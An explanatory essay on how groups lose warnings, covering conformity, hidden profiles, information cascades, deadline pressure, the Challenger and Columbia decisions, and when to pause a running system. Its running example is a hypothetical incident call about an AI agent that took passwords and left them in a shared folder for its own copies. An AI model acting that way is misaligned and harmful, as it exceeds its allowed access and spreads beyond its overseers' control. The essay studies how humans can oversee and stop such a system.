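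Groupthink theory's reputation has hardly suffered. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, remarked that people had overconformed in accepting a concept meant to warn them about overconformity. The evidence supports only a handful of separate hazards. A leader who announces a preference early narrows the discussion. Isolation and the lack of an orderly procedure do too, though the evidence for them is somewhat thinner. Self-censorship, false unanimity and mindguarding all happen, but there is no good evidence that they occur together as a syndrome or that closeness causes them. A company therefore has no reason to break up a friendly incident team.

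### Conformity and the single ally

In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch showed how much pressure a group of near strangers can exert. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes students looking at a line and saying aloud which of three other lines matched its length. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The rest worked for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the subject's turn. Subjects gave the wrong answer about 37 percent of the time, even though the task was easy. When people judged the lines alone, 35 out of 37 made no errors, according to All About Psychology's *Would You Go Along With The Crowd*.

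Most of the subjects' answers were correct, though textbooks tend to emphasize the conformity and leave this out. About three quarters of the subjects gave in at least once. One opponent had almost no effect, two had some, and three had nearly as much as a larger group. A call of six people is therefore large enough for the full effect.

When one of Asch's confederates gave the right answer, subjects made only about a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Errors also fell, to 9 percent, when the lone dissenter gave an answer even further from the truth than the majority's. On the 2:10 a.m. call, then, the researcher may find it easier to raise a sound objection if somebody else has already objected to the plan, even for a bad reason.

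Losing an ally also makes it harder to resist the group. In one variation, the ally left partway through, saying he had an appointment with the dean. According to Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016), the subject then made more errors, though fewer than when the ally stayed and joined the majority. In another variation, the confederates all began with correct answers and gradually switched to wrong ones. Subjects could hold out while one other person still disagreed with the group.

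Asch's subjects could see the right answer. A person with a technical objection usually has only a half-remembered test result and a guess about what it means, so she has more reason to defer. But engineers on an incident call, unlike Asch's subjects, stand to lose something if the majority is wrong, and some will speak up for that reason alone.

### Taking silence for agreement

Unlike Asch's confederates, nobody on the invented call states a falsehood. The others say little, and the researcher has to guess what that means. She may make the mistake social psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*. Aldag explains that each member who disagrees with the preferred solution believes she is alone and therefore keeps quiet. Richard Schanck described it in 1932, forty years before Janis's book.

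Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland demonstrated this in 1987 with an article they had deliberately made almost impossible to understand. Students read it in small groups, and the experimenter told them to come to his office if they had serious trouble with it, but none came. Each knew that embarrassment had kept her in her seat, but tended to take the others' sitting still as a sign that they understood the article better than she did.

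James Westphal and Michael Bednar found something similar among outside directors of medium-sized American companies, who had much more at stake. Their survey, reported in 2005, showed that directors underestimated how many of their fellow directors shared their worries about the company's strategy. Where they underestimated this more, directors were less likely to voice their concerns, and poorly performing companies were more likely to keep their strategy.

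Pluralistic ignorance is easy to end, at least in principle, because it depends on a mistaken belief about what others think. If the researcher learns that the on-call engineer also doubts the plan, each has the ally that Asch's subjects needed. But pluralistic ignorance does not explain every shared silence. Most of the silent employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed knew that coworkers shared their concerns, so futility or fear explains their silence better.

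### What only one person knows

A fact can also stay out of a discussion without anyone holding it back. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities. When every member received all the information, 83 percent of groups chose him. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided his good qualities among the members so that each saw only some of them, while everybody saw his faults. The four members together still had all the information, but only about 18 percent of these groups chose him. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, in which the facts everyone shares favor one choice but the facts scattered among individuals show that another is better.

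Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Stasser and Titus later modeled discussion as a kind of sampling, in which a group mentions a fact if at least one person who knows it happens to bring it up. Suppose that each person on a call of six has a 20 percent chance of mentioning any particular fact that she knows. A fact that only the researcher knows then comes up 20 percent of the time. For a fact that all six know, the chance is

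1 − 0.8⁶ = 0.74.

Everyone on the call can see that the agent requested passwords from the server, so somebody will almost certainly mention it. Only the researcher remembers the shared folder, so it is less likely to come up, even if she is no shyer than anyone else.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everybody knew than of the facts that only one person knew. The difference was two standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. Groups with a hidden profile, where the facts needed to find the right answer were scattered among members, were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that shared more of these scattered facts made better decisions. Whether people met face to face or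 communicated by computer made no difference, so moving an incident discussion from a call to a chat channel probably won't help by itself.

The meta-analysis cannot show how often real incidents have this structure. Experimenters build hidden profiles so that the shared facts mislead, whereas in ordinary work the facts everyone knows are often the important ones. But knowledge in an AI incident is divided among people in much the same way. One person has seen the logs, another ran the tests, and a third knows what customers use the system for.

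### How rational people lose a warning

In the last process, most of what the group knows is lost even though everyone speaks and reasons correctly. It doesn't require embarrassment or forgotten facts. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how an *information cascade* begins when earlier people's choices give later people good reason to ignore their own information.

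Suppose fifteen people must decide whether to stop an AI system or let it continue. Before they see any evidence, both choices are equally likely to be right. Each person then gets an independent private sign, such as a log entry or a test result, that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. People speak in turn, and each says only "continue" or "stop". Each wants to be right, considers wrongly continuing and wrongly stopping equally bad, and knows the others reason the same way. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own sign.

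The first person says what her sign indicates. If the second person's sign agrees, he says the same. If it disagrees, the two signs cancel out, and by the tie rule he still says what his sign indicates. Now suppose that both have said "continue" and the third person's sign says "stop". Each sign multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, in the direction it points. Her odds in favor of continuing are therefore

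(7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7) = 7/3,

which is a 70 percent chance that continuing is right. She should say "continue", and she would have said the same if her sign had agreed. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her and faces exactly the choice she faced. So does everyone after him. Thirteen people agree with the first two, and even if all thirteen have a sign that says "stop", nobody will ever find out.

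The chance that the group ends up right follows from taking speakers two at a time. Both signs in a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In either case a cascade begins. With the remaining probability, 0.42, the two disagree and the next pair starts afresh. If the line of speakers were endless, the cascade would be right with probability

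0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845.

With fifteen people there are seven pairs and one last speaker, who decides alone in the rare case that all seven pairs disagree:

0.845 × (1 − 0.42⁷) + 0.42⁷ × 0.7 = 0.844.

Speaking in turn therefore gets the right answer about 84 percent of the time. If the same fifteen people each write down what their own sign indicates before hearing anyone else, the majority is right whenever at least eight signs are. The probability of that is

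Σ (from *k* = 8 to 15) C(15, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(15 − *k*) = 0.950,

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of fifteen. The written vote is wrong 5 percent of the time and the spoken one nearly 16 percent, although both groups started with the same signs. On average, only about three and a half of the fifteen signs influence the spoken result.

| People | Right when they speak in turn | Right by a majority of written votes |
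|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 78% |
| 5 | 82% | 84% |
| 7 | 83% | 87% |
| 9 | 84% | 90% |
| 15 | 84% | 95% |
| 25 | 84% | 98% |

Under these assumptions, having people write down their views before anyone speaks gains only a couple of percentage points on a call of five or six. The gap becomes serious on larger calls, because a group that speaks in turn stops learning after the first few speakers.

Some of the assumptions make the spoken discussion look more accurate than it may be. If people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced instead of going with their own sign, its accuracy drops to about 75 percent, barely better than one person alone. Other assumptions favor the written vote, especially the assumption that the signs are independent. *Making better decisions in groups* points out that *groupthink*, used loosely, often just means that members have stopped being independent, and that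 pooling opinions helps less when people share the same experience or evidence. Suppose that a faulty dashboard misleads all fifteen people one time in five, and that each person is right often enough the rest of the time to keep their overall accuracy at 70 percent. The written vote can then never be right more than 80 percent of the time, however many people take part.

How bad each mistake is also matters. If everyone considered a wrong "continue" more than 7/3 times as bad as a wrong "stop", the first person would say "stop" whatever her sign indicated, and so would everyone else, which would make the group safer but no better informed.

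Giving reasons can also break a cascade. The third person's sign stays hidden only because she can only say "continue" or "stop". If she said "I'd continue, but my test result points the other way", the fourth person could count her evidence. People on a hurried call often give a verdict without reasons, much like the people in the model.

Cascades form among real people. In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt paid students to guess in turn which of two urns was in use, after each had privately seen one colored ball drawn from it. When the early guesses favored one urn, later students usually followed, even when their own draw pointed to the other. But people follow less readily than the model implies. Georg Weizsäcker reanalyzed 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that people stick to their own evidence more often than they should if they want to be right. This costs them money in the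 laboratory, but it gives whoever speaks next more information.

The model also shows when an expert should hold out. Suppose the third speaker ran the tests herself, so her sign is right 90 percent of the time while everyone else's is right 70 percent. Her sign points to "stop", but the first two speakers have said "continue". Her sign gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of stopping, and theirs together give odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favor of continuing. That leaves a 62 percent chance that she is right, so she should say "stop". Now suppose she speaks sixth, after five people have said "continue". If she realizes that the last three would have agreed with the first two whatever they had seen, the odds are unchanged and she should still say "stop". If she counts all five as independent evidence, she will think their signs favor continuing by (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, and conclude that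 she must have made a mistake.

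## Time pressure and the burden of proof

An expert with a good reason to dissent needs a few minutes to explain it and a group willing to listen. Psychologists have studied how threats and deadlines affect that willingness. The Challenger disaster shows that a group under pressure can also shift the burden of proof from one side to the other without anyone deciding to, an effect the psychologists' experiments do not cover.

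### What threats and deadlines do to a group

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that people, groups and organizations react to threats in a similar way, known as *threat rigidity*. They pay attention to fewer things, control passes to fewer and more senior people, and everyone falls back on what they have practiced most. Amabile and Conti (1999) describe a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. On the 2:10 a.m. call, a rigid team would read the logs it always reads, leave the choice to the commander, and block a server because that is what it does in ordinary break-ins.

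Falling back on habit might be the right response to a threat. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that later writers treat threat rigidity as a defect, although Staw and colleagues argued that it could be useful. A practiced response to a familiar problem saves time. According to the review *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, habit tends to fail when a threat is large, unforeseen and new. An AI agent that leaves stolen passwords for its own copies is a new threat in this sense.

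Staw and colleagues based their theory on earlier studies, without collecting new data. Later experiments have supported its claim about information better than its claim about control. In 1985, Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly put 24 groups of management students through a business simulation lasting several days. Groups under threat used less information, but control did not pass to fewer people. In 1991, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas found that Navy personnel under stress became more open to a partner's information, whether they were senior or junior. In their research review *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) still call for work on which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. A company probably has more reason to worry that people on an emergency call will overlook information than that the commander will suddenly stop listening.

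Research on the *need for closure*, the desire for any definite answer over continued uncertainty, deals more directly with deadlines. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes people "seizing" on an early answer and then "freezing" on it. Some people have a stronger need for closure than others, but circumstances also raise it. The University of Maryland's *The Need for Closure* lists time pressure, fatigue, noise and alcohol, and a night call involves at least the first two.

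In 1991 Kruglanski and Webster studied groups of Israeli scouts choosing the site of their annual camp. One scout in each group was secretly working with the researchers. In some groups he argued for a site the others did not want, either early in the discussion or close to the deadline. The others thought less of him when he dissented near the deadline. In laboratory discussions, groups also rejected a dissenter more strongly when a loud noise made it unpleasant to keep talking.

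The scouts rated the dissenter as a person, so the result concerns how group members judge a dissenter and does not show that groups decide worse. Researchers seem to have extended the experiment more often than they have repeated it. Kruglanski and Italian colleagues later found that groups under time pressure pushed members harder to conform and let a few people do more of the talking, which partly revives the idea that control concentrates in fewer people. Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014) warn that time pressure may affect more than motivation. People in a hurry also have less time to understand an unfamiliar argument, and may reject it for that reason alone.

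If the researcher on the call is like the scouts, she faces worse consequences for raising the same objection in the ninth minute than in the second. In the formula for when speaking up is worthwhile, the consequences of being wrong get worse as the deadline approaches, and her chance of being heard probably falls. Waiting until she is surer of her facts can therefore make her less likely to speak.

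### The Challenger teleconference

On January 27, 1986, NASA called off the launch of the space shuttle Challenger because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. The forecast for that time was 26 degrees Fahrenheit. In Utah, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, began to worry about the O-rings, pairs of rubber rings that sealed the joints between booster segments. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident printed long extracts from the testimony of those involved.

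When a booster ignited, the pressure bent each joint slightly open, and the first rubber ring had a fraction of a second to move into the gap and seal it. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing the gap with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A second ring stood behind the first, but it became less likely to seal as the joint opened further. Thiokol estimated that this ring was reliable only for the first 0.17 seconds, and Boisjoly feared that a slow first ring would use up that time.

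At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol presented its case by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, its vice president of engineering, gave the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, a year before, hot gas had blown past the first ring on both boosters and left soot that Boisjoly called black as coal. By his account, nobody in the room in Utah ever spoke in favor of launching.

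The NASA side asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was much worse, but he had no further data. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get measurements of how well cold rubber springs back.

They already had better evidence than they realized. The managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, and those flights showed no pattern by temperature. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above, three had damaged rings. All four flights at 63 degrees or below did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

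(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 0.0033,

or about 1 in 300. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had made this comparison. It would not have proved that the joint would fail, because on all 24 flights the boosters had held together, and no flight had been nearly as cold as the forecast. But it would have answered the objection about the warm flight.

Thiokol's case was weak partly because the engineers prepared it in haste. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), explains that the engineers set their own deadline so that NASA could decide before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. They divided the charts among themselves and faxed them without reviewing them together. NASA managers found errors that undercut the argument, and they challenged it more harshly than usual.

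George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful launches without it. He reportedly asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, and that he meant a 53-degree rule could hold up launches until spring.

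Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the boosters, had at first supported his engineers, but then he asked for five minutes to talk privately. Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad, but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, then stopped too. Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then made the decision without polling the engineers.

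The managers reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. The second argument was weak because in 1982 NASA had formally stopped counting the second ring as a backup.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line, called the evidence inconclusive and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, the NASA manager above Mulloy, asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA managers could not know what had happened while the line was muted. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next day, killing all seven people on board. Gas had escaped through a joint in the right booster.

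### How spoken objections fell silent

Boisjoly and Thompson objected repeatedly to the Challenger launch, to their own managers and in front of NASA, though people often cite the case as one of engineers who were afraid to speak. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and after 11 p.m. the engineers did not say that they still objected. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had had his say and respected management's right to decide, so he saw no point in going further.

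Other participants said less. Robert Ebeling, the engineer who had called the first meeting that afternoon, did not confront management that night and later felt he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center. He had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping boosters until it fixed the seals. When a Commission member asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." According to Vaughan, some participants had information that might have changed the outcome but deferred to people with more authority or more recent experience with the boosters.

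Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued with Mulloy and Reinartz while the line was on mute. He said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the launch. But his only remark on the open line had been about the second ring, and Hardy took it as support for launching.

The silence mattered because it changed what NASA believed. Hardy and William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, both told the Commission that they would have opposed the launch if they had known the engineers were still against it. They said this after the disaster, but Hardy had already said that evening that he would not overrule Thiokol. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the objection. If Reinartz had asked Boisjoly by name whether he had changed his mind, Boisjoly would probably have said no.

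### Who had to prove what

Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. On January 27 the burden of proof reversed. Boisjoly quoted a colleague who said it was up to the engineers to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund, explaining in testimony why he had changed his position, said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he did not notice the reversal until days later.

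No one could have supplied that proof. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, remarked to Boisjoly that five of the seals on Challenger's last flight did not fail, so anyone who had "proved" beforehand that all the seals would fail would have been wrong. The engineers could at best show that the risk was higher than usual and that nobody knew how much higher. This was a good reason to delay the launch, but it sounded like an admission that they had no case.

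On the Challenger call, the burden of proof shifted to the engineers without anyone announcing it. In the testimony, the shift appears as a series of reasonable technical requests for more data. The commissioners learned which side had carried the burden only by asking afterward. An incident commander can find out sooner by asking what the group will do if it gets no more evidence, which on that call was to launch.

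### Mistake or gamble

Vaughan attributes experienced people's acceptance of this standard to normalization of deviance, a process that began years before the teleconference. She had at first suspected, like many who wrote about the disaster soon afterward, that NASA managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. After working through the archives, she concluded that the launch was "mistake, not misconduct".

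The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one by 0.053 inches. By 1984 NASA accepted the possibility of 0.090 inches of erosion, because a test ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed. In April 1985 a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal. NASA placed a formal restriction on further launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although engineers had not solved it. The Thiokol engineer who wrote the request told the Commission that he did so "Because I was asked to do it."

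As Vaughan tells it, each of these steps looked sensible at the time. Only some flights had damage. Each time, engineers found a local cause, fixed it and ran tests, and the next flights often had no damage. Following the rules for assessing risk reassured them that the results were sound. Senior officials, who had to review a shuttle with 60 million parts, relied on what the booster team told them. By January 1986 people treated a damaged O-ring as normal, and anyone who wanted to stop a launch because of one was asking for an exception. Vaughan also reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage but no catastrophe.

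In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) rejects nearly all of this. He argues that talk of culture and routine hides a choice that particular people made. NASA had weakened its own safety program, and managers went ahead against the engineers' unanimous advice without telling the crew about the O-rings. He thinks following the rules is no excuse when urgent conditions call for breaking them. He also cites Feynman's answer to the claim that the rings had a threefold safety margin. A new bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through does not have a safety margin of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

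Part of the dispute is factual. Vaughan says managers broke no rules by keeping the argument from their superiors. Mulloy agreed, because his own level of management had settled the matter and no written launch criterion covered joint temperature. But Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, testified that program requirements obliged the managers to bring critical problems to him. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer", which sounds more like a choice than a habit.

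The evidence for a deliberate gamble with lives is still thin. Hardy promised not to launch over Thiokol's objection, which a manager willing to gamble would hardly have done. Vaughan's account better explains why so many people found the decision ordinary, but it explains less well why the managers held firm when McDonald and Boisjoly told them directly that this flight was different. Normalization had made O-ring damage acceptable within past experience, and the engineers were arguing that the next morning would fall outside that experience.

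The two readings lead to different remedies. If managers knowingly take risks, punishing them may deter others. But the threat of punishment does little when managers no longer see the danger, and Vaughan warns that their replacements will face the same pressures. She accepts that people should answer for the harm they cause, but she also wants regulators to change the conditions in which those people make decisions.

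Allinson argues that, whatever anyone's motives, the burden of proof always falls on those who want to change the existing state of affairs, which on January 27 meant the people who wanted to launch. This gives a sensible answer for a shuttle on the ground. But an AI system in an incident is already running, so the same rule would require the person who wants to stop it to prove her case. Deciding who carries the burden requires comparing the harm of stopping the system with the harm of letting it run.

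### When to pause

Suppose a pause costs *C*, and failing to pause when the danger is real costs *L*. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, and a pause would prevent the whole loss, then pausing costs *C* for certain and continuing costs *p* × *L* on average. The group should pause when *p* × *L* > *C*, that is, when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

If a pause costs $200,000 and the harm would cost $20 million, the group should pause whenever the chance of harm is above 1 percent. The researcher on the call thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent is still sharing passwords. By her estimate the agent has probably stopped, but the group should still pause, because continuing would cost $2 million on average. A commander who wants to be 90 percent sure of the harm before pausing is using a threshold 90 times too high.

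The rule helps explain what the two sides on the Challenger call were arguing about. In the first phone call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later the next day, which would have made *C* a delay of a few hours. By evening the engineers were proposing a minimum temperature, which Mulloy took as a requirement that might stop launches until April, so he was weighing a much larger *C*. An engineer who wants a pause should say how long it would last and what would end it, because hearers may otherwise imagine a much longer delay.

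They also disagreed about *p*, too widely for any discussion that night to settle. According to Allinson, NASA management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman estimated about 1 in 100 from past performance. The rule cannot settle an argument between estimates a thousand times apart, but it shows how much depends on the estimate and why someone should ask where it came from.

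If a pause would prevent only half the loss, because the agent has already copied some of the passwords elsewhere, the threshold doubles to 2 percent. A cheaper measure may also be enough. Suppose cutting off one server costs $20,000 and prevents 60 percent of the expected harm. The average total cost of each choice is then as follows.

| Chance that the danger is real | Continue | Restrict | Pause | Cheapest |
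|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $28,000 | $200,000 | Continue |
| 1% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Restrict |
| 10% | $2,000,000 | $820,000 | $200,000 | Pause |

Restricting the agent has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between about 0.2 and 2.3 percent. The security engineer's plan on the hypothetical call was therefore reasonable for someone who knew nothing about the shared folder.

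The group also has to count the losses of people who are not on the call. If other companies would bear $18 million of the $20 million, and the commander counts only her own company's $2 million, she will set the threshold at 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Allinson's complaint that nobody told the astronauts about the O-rings is similar, because the people a mistake would harm had no part in setting the standard of proof.

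### When continuing is right

A company that paused at every alert could waste a lot of money. Pausing for each of 100 alerts costs $20 million. If 2 of the alerts are real, the pauses avert $40 million of harm and are worth it. If only 1 in 200 is real, the pauses avert $10 million on average, and the company would do better to ignore every alert.

Few companies know which of these situations they are in. Frequent false alarms also change how people behave. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that meant nothing. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, telling them what share of the alarms would be true. About nine in ten students matched the share of alarms they answered to the share they were told would be true. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals,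 warned that 85 to 99 percent of hospital alarm signals needed no clinical action and that staff had become desensitized to them. It had received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths over three and a half years.

Matching is a poor strategy when a missed alarm costs far more than a false one. If 2 of every 100 alerts were real, a team that matched would pause for only 2 of the 100. If it could not tell real alerts from false ones, those pauses would avert $800,000 of harm on average and cost $400,000, for a net gain of $400,000. Pausing for every alert would bring a net gain of $20 million. The team's reluctance to do so is understandable, because it would see 49 needless pauses for every useful one.

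Usually the best response is to check an alert quickly before deciding whether to pause. Suppose an engineer can examine an alert for $10,000, and that this clears 95 percent of false alarms and never clears a real one. Even when only 1 alert in 200 is real, checking all 100 and pausing for those that remain costs about $2.1 million and averts $10 million in harm. But the harm may continue during the check, and if nobody sets a time limit, checking becomes another way to avoid pausing. OpenAI addresses this with a rule to pause unless staff clear an alert within 30 minutes.

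Continuing is right when a check has brought the probability below the threshold, or when stopping would not reduce the harm. It can also be right when stopping is itself dangerous. If a hospital uses the agent to route emergency calls and has no backup, *C* includes the patients who would wait longer for help, and the threshold could rise from 1 percent to 20 percent or more. The researcher's objection would be just as sound, but a commander who fully understood it could still reasonably leave the agent running.

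## How an objection weakens on its way to the decision-maker

A commander can weigh only the version of an objection that reaches her. Suppose the researcher is not on the 2:10 a.m. call and sends her warning through colleagues. She says that the agent may already have shared the passwords, so blocking the server won't contain it. The commander hears that there is an open question about passwords. People soften bad news and shorten it for busy listeners, so this can happen without anyone lying.

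### Reluctance to carry bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed that people avoid passing on bad news even when they had no part in causing it. They called this the *MUM effect*, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their experiment, students had to tell another participant about a phone call with good or bad news for him. When the news was good, the students tended to say so, but when it was bad they tended to mention only the call and leave the rest to the experimenter. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to rule out other explanations, such as an existing relationship between the two people or an obvious punishment for the messenger.

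People may be less willing to pass on bad news than good even when they never meet the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more of the postcards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The researchers compared good news only with bad, so finders may have been eager to deliver good news rather than reluctant to deliver bad news.

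*It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes a later experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news to pass on to someone who contacted them in person, by text or by e-mail. They were more reluctant to pass on bad news in all three cases, which suggests that they cared more about not upsetting the recipient than about looking bad. If so, promising engineers that they won't suffer for speaking up solves only part of the problem, and the commander also has to show that she wants to hear bad news. The stakes in these experiments were low, however, and an engineer who expects real harm has a stronger reason to be blunt.

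### Hints in the cockpit

People also speak less directly to those who outrank them. In the late 1990s, Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked airline captains and first officers what they would say to the other pilot in imagined situations, such as flying toward bad weather. Captains tended to give orders, while first officers tended to hint, which is a form of *mitigated speech*. *PS in Aviation (Special Edition)*, a summary for practitioners, reports that differences in power affect speaking up more than gender or culture does. Pilots of both ranks approved of a middle course, in which the speaker names the problem and says what "we" need to do. The researcher could say, "We need to pause the agent, because it may already have shared the passwords."

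Some crew members don't even hint. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew members, who reported staying silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up. Pursers, who supervise the cabin crew, and first officers stayed silent most often. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure.

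By contrast, *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyzed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 and found that at least one crew member raised a concern about a hazard in all but two. Both studies can be right, because people speak more readily when their own lives are in danger, and a recorder cannot capture the concerns they keep to themselves. The transcripts also exclude flights on which a warning prevented an accident, so they cannot show how often speaking up works.

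### Warnings that people hear and discount

Noort and colleagues also coded how others in the cockpit responded to each concern. Most responses were favorable, but in 33 accidents the crew repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. On Kalitta Air Flight 808, which stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the others were looking for a strobe light near the runway. They report that crews listened less to junior members than to captains, but the statistics for that comparison are inconsistent. The printed F value would give a p-value of about .25, not the stated .002.

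Agreeing with a concern did not always change what the crew did. Before Tower Air Flight 41 slid off a slippery runway in 1995, the first officer said, "I don't guess you'll be able to get much of a run-up." The captain replied, "No. Just do the best we can." Noort and colleagues cite this as an example of a captain affirming a concern, but he still attempted the takeoff.

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey, who studied failing software projects, used the term *deaf effect* for a manager's failure to act on a clear warning. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Michael Cuellar, Keil and Roy Johnson found that people took bad news about a project more seriously when the person reporting it seemed credible. Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur later found that managers were more likely to heed an auditor they saw as a partner than one they saw as an opponent.

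Unless a manager explains the decision, an outsider can't tell whether the manager failed to listen to the warning or listened and then overruled it. The experiments suggest that the same warning can succeed or fail depending on who delivers it, which is risky when managers trust someone on matters outside that person's expertise.

### Columbia: three requests for pictures

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank 82 seconds later and hit the left wing at about 500 miles an hour. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Foam had struck shuttles for two decades without destroying one. The Board explains that NASA had come to treat foam damage as normal, much as it had treated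 O-ring damage before Challenger.

Carbon panels protected the front edge of the wing, and heat-resistant tiles covered the underside. If the foam had made a hole in either, hot gas could enter the wing when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit to check for damage, and three requests were made through different people.

On January 17 Bob Page, who led the group reviewing the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, for better pictures. On January 21 a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance phoned Lambert Austin, NASA's head of shuttle systems integration, with the same request on behalf of employees analyzing the damage. The analysts, called the Debris Assessment Team, also sent a request that day through Rodney Rocha, their NASA co-chair. Rocha e-mailed his engineering managers that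 without better pictures the team's answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". He asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Rocha wrote to his own department because mission managers had given the team little direction. Partly because he sent the request there, those managers later saw the pictures as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

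Hale and Austin had both contacted the military by the morning of January 22, but NASA withdrew its request for pictures within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, had asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for pictures, and none could name one, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. Ham has said she didn't know that its members wanted pictures, although the Board thinks Austin probably told her about the contractor employees' concerns. According to notes the Board obtained, she also said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it."

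Members of the Debris Assessment Team took this as a final refusal of their own request, but it was partly a response to Page's. They discussed whether they had a "mandatory need" for pictures, and when the Board later asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. They were in the same position as the Challenger engineers, because they had to show that the wing was in danger before they could get the pictures they needed to show it.

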